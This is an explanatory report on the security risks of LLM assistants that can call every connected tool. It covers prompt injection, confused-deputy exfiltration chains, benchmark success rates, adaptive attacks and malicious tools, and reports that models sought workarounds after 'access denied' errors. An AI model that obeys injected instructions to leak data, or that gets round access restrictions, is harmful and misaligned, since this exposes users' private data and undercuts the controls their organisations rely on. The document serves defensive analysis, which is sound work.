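# Applications in which one language model can call every tool: the single point of failure and the alternatives

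## What is the centralised single-LLM pattern, and why is it used?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it can draft an email but cannot send one. Developers connect models to tools, which are functions that the surrounding application runs when the model outputs a request for them, such as opening a file, searching a customer database or posting a message. Products that supply tools are called plugins, connectors or actions, among other names. In the centralised single-LLM pattern, one model with one shared context may call any available tool at any point. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next output: the developer's instructions, the conversation, the tool descriptions and any results the tools have returned so far.

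Granados points out in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (2026) that without tools, the model suggests a list of steps and the user has to carry them out one by one. With tools, the application can open the calendar, find the document and send the message at the model's request. But anyone who influences what the model writes also influences what the application does, and in the centralised pattern that influence extends to every tool.

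### The tool-calling loop

In *Les Dissonances*, a study of how a malicious tool can interfere with other tools, Li, Liao and Cui (2025) divide a tool in the common programming frameworks into four elements: a name, a description in ordinary language of when and how to use it, a specification of the arguments it accepts, and the function that does the work. The model works from the first three, which it receives as text, while the function stays with the application.

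Suppose a user asks an assistant to answer a supplier's email and attach the delivery schedule. The application first places the tool descriptions in the model's context, next to the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model then outputs a short structured request with the name of a tool, say `read_email`, and values for its arguments. Because the model can only output text, the application parses this request and runs the function with its own credentials. It adds the result, here the full text of the supplier's message, to the context and runs the model again. This time the model may request `read_file` to open the schedule, and on the next pass `send_email`. The loop ends when the model answers the user without requesting another tool. A session is one continuous run of this kind, with one context.

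In this loop, the model selects each step based on whatever is in its context, whereas in conventional software a programmer decides in advance which function runs after which. Tool results are added to the same context that holds the instructions, so the supplier's words can influence which recipient and attachment the model selects for the reply. Applications also commonly return error messages from failed calls to the model so that it can correct the arguments and try again.

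The loop has changed little since the first consumer products. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) describes it in the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023. Once a user had enabled a plugin, the platform gave the model the plugin's description and list of operations. The model used the description to decide whether a request called for the plugin, then chose an operation and the data to send. That data could include details the user had not typed into the request, such as their country and state.

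### The Model Context Protocol

Early plugins used formats specific to a single platform. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools. The application, or "host", runs client software that connects to MCP servers, which are programs that each offer a set of tools. The client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tools' definitions. When the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, then passes the result back to the model. The example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the July 2026 specification, is `get_weather`, which takes a location and returns a line of text with the temperature and sky conditions.

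The chapter describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them automatically, guided by its context and the user's prompts. It also recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. Both recommendations use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards marks something as recommended but not required, so an application that runs every call without asking for confirmation can still conform.

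The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require applications to centralise. Its overview limits the standard to exchanging context and leaves developers to decide how their applications use models and manage what the servers provide. A developer could give each server its own model, but using one model for all of them is easier. According to MCP's *Client best practices*, naive hosts give the model the tool definitions from every connected server at the start of each conversation.

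Since the July 2026 revision, the protocol no longer keeps a session, so a server that has to keep state between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model repeats in its next call. Continuity between calls therefore depends on the model's context. The revision also allows a server to vary its list of tools with the authorisation attached to a request, for instance by returning only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, but forbids it to vary the list as a side effect of earlier requests on the connection. The server's list can thus reflect who the user is, but the host has to make any selection based on what the user has asked for or what the model has since read.

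### An office assistant with 12 tools

The running example is an invented office assistant with one model, one context and 12 tools, grouped here by main role.

| Main role | Tools |
|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | `read_email`, `fetch_page`, `read_calendar` |
| Read private data | `read_file`, `read_notes`, `read_contacts`, `query_customers`, `read_payroll` |
| Send data out | `send_email`, `post_message` |
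| Change records | `delete_file`, `update_record` |

In practice, a single tool often belongs to several of these groups. A mailbox holds private correspondence as well as strangers' messages. `fetch_page` reads web pages, but it can also send data out, because whoever runs the site receives the requested address and any data in it. `read_file` can open a document written by someone outside the company, and `query_customers` may return a comment that a customer typed into a form. If customers can see their own records, `update_record` can also send data out. Because tool names are a poor guide, sorting real tools into these groups requires checking what each one can do.

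### Prompt injection, the confused deputy and least privilege

Untrusted text is text that someone other than the user or developer could have written. Prompt injection means placing instructions in text the model reads so that it follows them against the wishes of the user or developer. In the office assistant, the supplier's email might end with an instruction to look up the payroll and email it to a certain address. The model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so it may treat that instruction as part of its task. A session in which the model follows an attacker's instructions is a manipulated session. The session's reach is the data the model can read and the actions it can take through its tools. Sending private data to an attacker is called exfiltration.

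In computer security, this kind of problem is called a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into using it for them. In Norman Hardy's 1988 account, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The operating system had checked that the compiler had permission to write there, but it had no way to determine on whose behalf the compiler was acting.

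The office assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It is allowed to read the payroll because its user is, although the supplier is not. When the model calls `read_payroll`, the payroll system checks the assistant's credentials and accepts them. MCP servers must implement access controls, but a control of this kind allows the call because it only checks whether the caller has permission to use the tool.

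Least privilege is the rule that a component should hold only the authority its current task needs. Answering the supplier takes only `read_email`, `read_file` and `send_email`. The assistant holds 12 tools, so an attacker could also use the nine that the task doesn't need. Cutting the set to three would put the payroll and the customer database out of reach, but the session still wouldn't be safe, because `read_file` and `send_email` are enough to send the wrong document to the wrong person.

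### Why developers connect everything to one model

The pattern is used mainly because useful tasks span several applications. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving each app its own model instance, describes what such a separation would have to preserve. In one example, a user wants to book a flight. The model finds the flight through a travel app and fills in the name, date of birth, passport details, seating class and credit card number from earlier conversation. In another, a user wants to attach a file from a cloud drive to an email, and the model works out which operations retrieve the file from the drive app and attach it in the email app. In a third, a user wants the cheapest ride, and the model queries several ride-sharing apps, compares the fares and books.

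This works without anyone having written a link between the drive app and the email app. Twelve tools form 66 possible pairs, and a programmer connecting them by hand would have to decide in advance which pairs matter and in what order. A model that sees all 12 descriptions can combine tools in ways no one planned. The cases are illustrations and do not measure how often people want such combinations, but an assistant that could not move a file from the drive to the mailbox would almost certainly disappoint.

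Shared memory is another reason to use this pattern. Because requests, answers and tool results all stay in one context, a user can follow up with "send her the other one as well" and expect it to work. The shared context also lets the travel app in the flight case receive the passport number, but it makes that number available to any other app the model calls. Wu and colleagues note that a model might pass a travel app the personal data it had collected for a symptom checker, even without an attacker.

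The pattern also takes little code. Li and colleagues give an example in LangChain, a widely adopted framework for building applications on language models. The developer imports a Wikipedia tool, obtains a set of Gmail tools with one call, adds the two lists together and passes the result to a single model. The program takes up less than a page, and connecting another service takes a few more lines. With separate contexts or a permission scheme, the developer would have to decide which data may pass from one part to another, and the short program has nowhere to specify this.

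Frameworks also encourage developers to give the model many tools. Li and colleagues report that the official documentation advises importing whole toolkits rather than picking individual tools, so that the model can select the most suitable one and does not fail because the developer left out a tool it needed. This is sensible engineering advice, but it is close to the opposite of least privilege. The developer supplies more tools than any one task will use, in case they are needed, and all of them are available in every session. For example, an assistant that the developer wanted only to read mail may also be able to send it.

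Zhang and Jiang (2026) make a more deliberate case for central reasoning in *Linglong Agent Service*. They describe software that runs the model and keeps the tool descriptions and conversation history on one parent machine, and carries out commands on others. Their example is a coding assistant that has to work on a graphics server behind a company's network barrier. The operator could install a complete assistant on every such machine, but that can duplicate configuration and scatter the records. Zhang and Jiang argue that conversation histories, summaries and traces of past tool calls are useful for later work, and are easier to inspect and relate to one another when one service manages them.

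They write that centralisation "introduces availability, privacy, and authority concentration costs". If the parent machine fails, the work stops. The parent also holds the entire history and can operate every machine connected to it. Their software authenticates the clients that connect but has no permissions for individual tools, and they list enforceable control over tool calls as a gap. They frame the design as expected benefits, including the number of environments the assistant can work in, minus costs, including losses when things go wrong, but they have not estimated any of these terms. The paper is an early draft (version 0.1, November 2026) with regression tests but no comparison against a decentralised alternative, so the advantages remain a reasoned expectation.

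Their design also concentrates authority less than the office assistant does. Each request selects only one machine for execution, and the main model can delegate work to other models that have their own contexts and tool sets. A system can therefore manage its history centrally and still divide some authority. The argument supports keeping records and coordination together, but it does not show that one model needs every tool at every moment.

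### What changes when the model searches for its tools

For some time, the space taken up by tool descriptions limited this pattern in practice. Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and can take in only a limited number at once. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, a page in its developer documentation, puts the tool definitions for a typical set-up with five services (GitHub, Slack, Sentry, Grafana and Splunk) at about 55,000 tokens before the model has done any work. The model also becomes worse at picking the right tool when it has more than 30 to 50 available.

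Current systems avoid this by letting the model search for tools. In Anthropic's version, the developer still sends the full definition of every tool with each request, but marks most of them for deferred loading. The context initially contains only a search tool and the few unmarked definitions. When the model needs another tool, it writes a query, and Anthropic's servers compare it with the names, descriptions and arguments of all the tools in the catalogue. They return up to five matches by default and insert the full definitions into the conversation. The model can then call those tools without searching again, including in later turns.

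Anthropic reports that tool search typically cuts the space taken by tool definitions by more than 85 per cent. In an engineering post, it also reports that accuracy rose with search in internal tests on large tool libraries, from 49 to 74 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. These are a vendor's own tests on models it has since replaced, but the gains are consistent with the known problems models have with long tool lists.

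Practice in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic's kit for building agents turns search on by default, except for some models and hosting platforms. Core tools for running commands and for reading and editing files load at the start regardless, according to Anthropic's *Tool search* guide. According to OpenAI's *Tool search* guide, developers have to switch search on in the Responses API, whereas the Agents API automatically defers MCP tools where the model and provider support it. The Agents API still loads a developer's own functions at the start by default. MCP hosts that follow the protocol's advice on progressive discovery still fetch all the tool definitions from their servers, but wait to show them to the model.

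Tool search does not enforce least privilege. The model cannot call a deferred tool until a search has returned it, but the model writes the query, and with Anthropic's tool it can also raise the number of results from five to as many as 10,000. The hosted versions look for tools that match the query and do not check whether the user's task calls for them. If the office assistant used search, the attack in the supplier's email would take only one more step. The model would search for "payroll", receive the definition of `read_payroll` and call it. Anthropic says its tool saves tokens "while maintaining access to your full tool library", which helps the developer but means that a manipulated session can still reach the same tools as it could without search.

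Tool search may increase the number of tools one model can call in practice. Developers who left tools out to save space, or to keep the model from choosing badly, have less reason to do so when a single request can include up to 10,000 deferred tools.

OpenAI's guide describes client-executed search, in which the model issues the query but the developer's application performs the lookup and decides which tool definitions to return. The model cannot use tools that the application does not return. The application could therefore withhold `read_payroll` during a session that began with a supplier's email, but only if the developer wrote that rule into the lookup. An application that simply returned the best match would provide the payroll tool just as hosted search does.

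## Why does the pattern create a single point of failure?

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone is enough to make the whole system fail. In the centralised pattern that component is the model, and it fails when it requests a tool call that serves an attacker. The argument has four premises:

1. Trusted and untrusted text enter the same context.
2. The model cannot reliably tell them apart.
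3. The application runs whichever tool the model requests, so the model's choice is also the decision about access.
4. The session's authority is the combined authority of all its tools.

If all four hold, a stranger who gets text into the context may be able to reach everything the tools can reach. The conclusion requires all four. An assistant with no payroll tool would not expose the payroll to a supplier, whatever the model did. A model that never treated a supplier's instructions as its user's would also prevent the exposure, and AI developers have worked hard to build one.

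### How one wrong choice reaches every tool

The application can label the supplier's email as outside content when adding it to the context, and AI developers train models to give such content less weight than instructions from the application's developer or the user. But this training only gives the model a tendency to follow that ranking, and no separate program enforces it.

A shared context also lets one tool affect how the model uses another. In Wu and colleagues' ride-sharing example, a user wants the cheapest ride and has several ride-sharing apps installed. One app could direct the model to inflate a competitor's fare whenever the user asks for a comparison. The user would then book the wrong ride, even though the competitor's app had worked correctly.

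In conventional software, separate programs usually hold separate credentials. An attacker who takes over a mail program can read the mail, but must still pass the payroll system's access check to see anyone's salary. The office assistant is a confused deputy with credentials for both mail and payroll, so it passes that check whether the instruction came from the user or the supplier.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) finds the same problem across the research literature. It covers 116 papers and sorts threats by the part of the system they exploit. It traces every surveyed attack on tool execution to one cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion" (in computer security, a principal is a party on whose authority a program acts). Chu also observes that authorised actions can cause harm in combination even when each is harmless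 alone. For example, the assistant may routinely read the payroll and send emails, but it could leak salaries by doing one after the other. Chu sorted the threats without a second reader to check the results, so the claim that every attack on tool execution has the same cause depends on Chu's judgement.

Once the assistant has read the supplier's email, stealing the payroll takes at least two more calls, one to read the records and one to send them. The model could refuse at either step, but these are not separate safeguards, because the supplier's instruction stays in the context on every pass, along with the results of any calls the model has already made because of it. A confirmation prompt would be a separate safeguard, since a person would make the decision, but only if the application shows one and the user reads it.

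The risk from one hostile message can be written as p × L, where p is the probability that the model follows the attacker's instruction and L is the damage the session can then do. A better model lowers p, but connecting another tool can raise L, even if no one ever uses that tool for a legitimate task.

### Counting the chains in the office assistant

To steal data through the office assistant, an attacker needs the model to take in the attacker's text, read private data and send it out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The assistant has three tools that bring in outside text, five that read private data and two that send data out. Choosing one tool of each kind gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 exfiltration chains.

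One chain runs from `read_email` to `read_payroll` to `send_email`. Another starts with a web page and ends with the customer database posted in a chat channel. Replying to the supplier uses only one of the 30 chains, from `read_email` to `read_file` to `send_email`.

Because the numbers multiply, a single new tool can add many chains. If the developer connects a third outbound tool, such as one that creates a public link to a document, it can complete any of the 3 × 5 = 15 combinations of outside text and private data, so the total rises from 30 to 45. A fourth source of outside text would add 10 chains to the original 30, and a sixth source of private data would add six. Removing `post_message` would leave the assistant with 15 chains, and removing both outbound tools would leave it with none.

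The count is too low because it gives each tool only one role. Counting `fetch_page` as an outbound tool as well raises the total to 45 without any new tools. `read_email` also returns private correspondence, so it can form a chain with `send_email` alone. Some damage can also happen without sending anything out. Three sources of outside text and two tools that change records give six more ways for a stranger's message to lead to a deleted file or an altered record.

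All 30 chains depend on the same model following the attacker's instructions, so having 30 of them does not make a successful attack 30 times as likely. Once the model follows those instructions, though, the attacker has 30 chains to choose from. To block them one at a time, the developer would need 30 rules, plus 15 more after connecting a third outbound tool, and could still lose the payroll if one rule were missing.

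### Outages and honest mistakes

Engineers also use "single point of failure" in a reliability sense, for a component whose breakdown stops the service. If the company that hosts the office assistant's model has an outage, none of the 12 tools can be used through the assistant, just as Zhang and Jiang's system stops when its parent machine fails.

The usual remedy for an outage is a second model with the same 12 tools, which can take over when the first is unavailable. This does not limit what a manipulated session can do, and it gives attackers another model to try. Requiring two models to agree before each call could help, provided that the same text does not mislead both. Users notice an outage immediately, but they may miss a manipulation because the assistant can answer the supplier's email correctly and send the payroll elsewhere in the same session.

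A model can also misuse its tools with no attacker involved. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a user has installed a fiction-writing app with instructions to be imaginative and a symptom checker with instructions to be objective. Both sets of instructions are in the shared context, so the model may apply either one to the wrong app. A user who asks the office assistant to "send Anna the latest figures" may have two contacts called Anna and several files that fit the description. Because the assistant can read the payroll, it might send everyone's salaries.

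OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its new model, includes a test of mistakes like these. OpenAI gave its models tasks in workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The instructions were ambiguous, some of the resources looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, caused harm, such as an unauthorised transaction or a data leak, in 3.4 per cent of cases, compared with 18.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

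OpenAI then gave the models the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. The rate fell to 8.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol but only to 3.0 per cent for Astra. Astra's separate rate for data exfiltration did not improve, at 4.3 per cent without the policy and 4.5 per cent with it. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so these are not error rates for ordinary office work. But they suggest that telling a model to ask first only weakly protects data it can already read and send.

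In another of OpenAI's tests, a model ran into a restriction, such as an "access denied" error, partway through a task. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64 per cent of runs, and Astra did so in 19 per cent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Still, a model with 12 tools has more ways around a restriction than one with three.

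These errors can occur without any untrusted text. A model immune to prompt injection could still misread a request and, if it has the authority, act on its mistake.

### How well current models resist prompt injection

The strongest objection to the argument is that a robust enough model would remove the security problem. If the model never followed an attacker's instructions, p would be zero, the size of L would no longer matter to an attacker, and the developer could keep the convenience of a single model with every tool. Results from 2026 make this objection much stronger than it was in 2025.

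The security firm Gray Swan has a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that the model reads while working. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, against which attackers succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time with one attempt and 2.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. The figures for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5 and 5.5 per cent. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5 per cent of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

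The result was even better in Anthropic's browser tests, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. However, Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

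GPT-6 Astra also improved on its predecessor. Gray Swan tested it on 1,810 attacks across coding, tool use and computer use that aimed to cause harm such as data theft, data destruction or unauthorised payments. With OpenAI's safeguards on, the estimated chance that an attack would succeed at least once in 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of the time, up from 96.23 per cent.

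GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, both within 15 attempts. The attacks or the test settings must have differed, so Opus 5's 2.0 per cent and Astra's 8.5 per cent do not show which model is safer, or by how much.

OpenAI's two results for Astra also differ by more than repeated attempts would explain. A failure rate of 0.21 per cent per attempt would give about 3 per cent over 15 independent attempts, well below the 8.5 per cent that Gray Swan estimated. One likely reason is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models. Astra had therefore been trained against this kind of attack, and the outside test is probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar ones.

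Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios does not establish that the success rate is zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser assistant meets, the result would be compatible with up to 2.3 per cent of such situations being vulnerable, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Attackers, however, look for situations in which their attacks work rather than choosing them at random.

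The same model's results can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attack succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt the figure had reached 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. Opus 4.6 dates from February 2026 and Anthropic has replaced it several times, but the gap suggests that a score from one environment may not apply to another. A good result in coding would be little evidence of how well an office assistant that reads email resists attack.

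The objection also assumes that developers will use the most robust models, but robustness varies widely between models. In Gray Swan's public tracker from late 2026, the probability of compromise across 15 attacks was 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 per cent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models that anyone can download were generally more vulnerable than those available only through their developer. A company might choose a downloadable model to keep private data on its own machines, and then connect that model to all of the data.

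### What happens when attackers try again

An attacker who can send one email can usually send a hundred. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. The probability that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The probability of at least one success is therefore

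1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 per cent.

Anthropic has reported a 1 per cent success rate for an attacker who combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that figure as a meaningful risk.

If the success rate of a single attempt falls to a fifth, the attacker needs about five times as many attempts for the same chance of success. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 per cent, 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 18 per cent of the time, and it would take 500 to reach 63 per cent. A lower rate is useful protection where each attempt takes a lot of effort or is likely to be noticed, but sending email takes little effort, and the assistant may read the messages before any person does.

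The measured results show that real attempts are not independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-attempt rate, assuming independent attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
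| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% in 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% in 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% in 15 |

The measured rate is lower in every row, most likely because some situations are much easier to attack than others. (Opus 4.5 also reached 63 per cent after 100 attempts, but this is a coincidence, since its single-attempt rate was nearly five times the 1 per cent in the calculation.) Suppose an attack always succeeds in one of 100 test scenarios and never in the other 99. The average success rate is then 1 per cent, however often the attacker tries. Real tests fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence between attempts.

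This is only partly reassuring. The formula overstates how quickly repeated attempts succeed on average, but an attacker who has found the weak scenario can expect to succeed faster than that average.

The same dependence matters when an attacker sends one message to many people. Suppose 1,000 employees each have an office assistant built on the same model, and hostile emails succeed in 0.2 per cent of sessions on average. The expected number of manipulated sessions per email is two, and if the sessions were independent, the actual number would usually be close to that. But they all run the same model on the same text, so a typical email might fail everywhere while a rare one succeeds in hundreds of sessions. Both cases can produce the same average success rate on a benchmark.

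### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can also learn from their failures, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. For example, someone who sees the assistant ignore a blunt command can rewrite it as a note from the finance department. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure this adaptation. Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks came from contests held up to April 2026, about five months before Astra's release, so their writers could not have tuned them to the finished model.

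Many published defences fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. In the original tests, attack success rates had been near zero for most of these defences, but those tests had used attackers who did not know about the defence or did not respond to it. The researchers designed attacks for each defence and adjusted them according to what worked. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

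Those results do not carry over directly to the models of late 2026, because they concern particular defences on older models. The researchers also had time and computing power that many criminals would lack. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

AI developers have responded by automating the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model trained through self-play, in which attacking and defending models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI built it partly because human testers could not keep up, and partly because its latest models scored so well on the common robustness tests that the results no longer distinguished one model from another. It has since retired two of its own prompt-injection tests for the same reason, including one on connectors. Astra was trained with this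 approach, and its results on Gray Swan's attacks suggest that the benefit extends beyond the attacker it practised against. But Astra is still well short of immune, with an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent within 15 attempts, even though the attacks did not adapt to it.

Further training may never bring the rate to zero, partly because of how language models work. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar position. Its post from the same month, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, compares the problem with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the database never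 treats the data as a command, but language models have no equivalent way to keep the two apart.

The NCSC therefore regards a language model as an "inherently confusable" deputy and doubts that developers will ever eliminate prompt injection as they can the database attack. Its post predates the strongest results of 2026, in which models make fewer mistakes but still do not separate instructions from data. Training has considerably reduced the p in p × L, but there is no guarantee that it will reach zero. The NCSC advises developers to limit what a manipulated model can do, and to consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

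## How far do manipulated sessions reach in experiments?

Attack success rates do not measure how much an attacker can take. In *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), Zhao, Hou and colleagues surveyed the tools that public MCP servers offer, then tried to steal data through ten combinations of them.

They assume a fairly weak attacker who cannot tamper with the application, the model or any MCP server and does not know which tools the victim has connected. The attacker can only place text where one of those tools will read it, such as a forum post, and receive data at an email address or website. The theft then follows the same three steps as in the office assistant.

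### What public MCP servers offer

Zhao and colleagues gathered servers from two public directories and one open-source list, and kept the 1,360 that a single command can download and start. They connected a client to each server and requested its list of tools. The lists contained 12,230 tools in total.

A language model read each server's tool descriptions and marked the tools that seemed able to bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. Three reviewers checked its answers and settled disagreements by majority vote. This stage produced 5,666 candidates.

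A tool's description can be wrong, so the researchers also ran the candidate tools. They wrote a request for each suspected capability, sent it through an ordinary MCP application and examined the logs. Where they could, they planted fake secrets to see whether a tool read them or sent them on. These runs confirmed at least one capability in 1,062 tools (8.7 per cent of the total) on 370 servers (27.2 per cent).

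| Confirmed capability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Brings in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Reads private data | 406 | 155 |
| Sends data out | 190 | 96 |
| At least one of these | 1,062 | 370 |

Few tools have more than one capability. Two have all three, including `execute-command`, which runs any command on the user's computer and so can download a page, read a file and upload it. Only two servers offer all three capabilities, so the danger comes mostly from combining servers, and reviewing them one at a time would rarely reveal a complete chain.

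A rough calculation from the server counts shows how quickly combinations become dangerous. A single server picked at random from the census would provide all three capabilities about 0.15 per cent of the time. Five servers would together do so about 5 per cent of the time, ten about 21 per cent and 20 about 60 per cent. Real users do not pick at random, and anyone building an office assistant will want email, files and the web, which can be enough for a complete chain.

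The census probably undercounts capable tools. About 30 per cent of the servers needed access tokens that the researchers found hard to obtain, and others needed complicated supporting software or did not run reliably. Some of the 4,604 unconfirmed candidates may therefore work for a user who has set them up properly. But a directory lists many servers that hardly anyone uses. Of the 370 servers with a confirmed capability, 82 had at least 100 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of developer interest. The census does not record which servers people install together, so it cannot show what share of users is exposed.

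### Ten toolchains, ten trials each

To test whether such combinations work in practice, Zhao and colleagues picked ten tools for each step, favouring popular ones. They made nine chains by randomly pairing tools from different servers, and a tenth using tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. For each chain, they published hostile text and made a routine request that led the model to read it. The model ran in Cursor, a programming application, on its default "Auto" setting. A trial succeeded only if private data reached the attacker's destination.

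| Source of outside text | Private data | Way out | Successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Local file | Gmail | 8 |
| Web page | Program settings | Notion | 7 |
| Web page | Excel file | Feishu document | 6 |
| Web page | Slack history | Email campaign | 4 |
| Gmail | Record of recent tool calls | New issue in a tracker | 3 |
| Microsoft 365 email | Microsoft 365 mailbox | Microsoft 365 email | 3 |
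| Web page | Environment variables | Slack message | 2 |
| Web page | Linear projects | Monday.com item | 2 |
| Web page | Database | Linear issue | 1 |
| Web page | Monday.com board | Discogs folder | 0 |

Nine of the ten chains worked at least once, and 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The hostile text reached the model's context in every trial. In the 64 that failed, the model did not act on the instructions or did not complete them.

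Zhao and colleagues attribute the differences to how naturally the tools fit together. Reading a file and emailing it is an ordinary office task, whereas copying a work plan into the name of a folder in a music catalogue is not. If this is right, the 30 chains in the office assistant are not equally useful to an attacker. But the trials do not isolate this cause, because every chain used different tools. With only ten trials, even the chain that never worked could have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

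Cursor ran every call without asking for confirmation. This is fairly realistic: Zhao and colleagues cite usage figures from Anthropic in which about 20 per cent of new users approve all actions automatically, rising to over 40 per cent with experience. It is less realistic that the user always asked for the attacker's content. The trials show what can happen once hostile text arrives, but they don't estimate how often it does.

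### The same tools with different models

The researchers then repeated the most successful chain, from web page to local file to Gmail, with seven model options in five applications. They worded the hostile text in three ways (forceful, polite and encoded) and tried each wording five times. The table gives the totals.

| Model | Successful thefts | Trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |
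| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| Cursor's "Auto" setting | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |

All seven had the same three tools, so they had the same reach. In p × L, L stayed fixed while p ranged from zero to three-quarters.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that a given model behaves similarly in different applications, but GPT-4.1 is an exception. It sent the file to the attacker in nine of 15 trials in Codex, OpenAI's coding application, but in none of the 15 trials in Cline or the 15 in Cherry Studio. The application can evidently affect the model's behavior too, perhaps because each one gives the model its own instructions.

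The two zeros do not hold for other attacks. One group of tests in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) covers work such as preparing legal filings. In these tests, indirect attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 26.6 per cent of cases and against GPT-5.2, a successor to GPT-5, in about 65 per cent. Against Claude Opus 4.6, they succeeded in 9.5 or 12.5 per cent, depending on the software around the model. The tasks and attacks differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, so the results do not mean that OpenAI's models became weaker.

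One of the most effective attacks in that group replaced the recipient of a confidential email and succeeded in up to 88.2 per cent of cases. Such an attack needs no unusual sequence of tool calls, because the user already wants the model to send an email and the attacker only has to change the address.

### A malicious tool beside a legitimate one

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the attacker supplies a tool instead of a message. The peer-reviewed version of *Les Dissonances* argues that this is realistic because volunteers contribute many of the tools developers import, and the repositories that distribute them do little security checking.

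The malicious tool offers a small service that a legitimate tool seems to need. One of the legitimate tools targeted in the study looks up financial news and requires a company's ticker symbol. The researchers added a tool described as converting company names into ticker symbols, and the model called it first, even though it could already supply the symbols of well-known companies itself. Other malicious tools offered to check the format of an address, explain an error message or validate the targeted tool's results.

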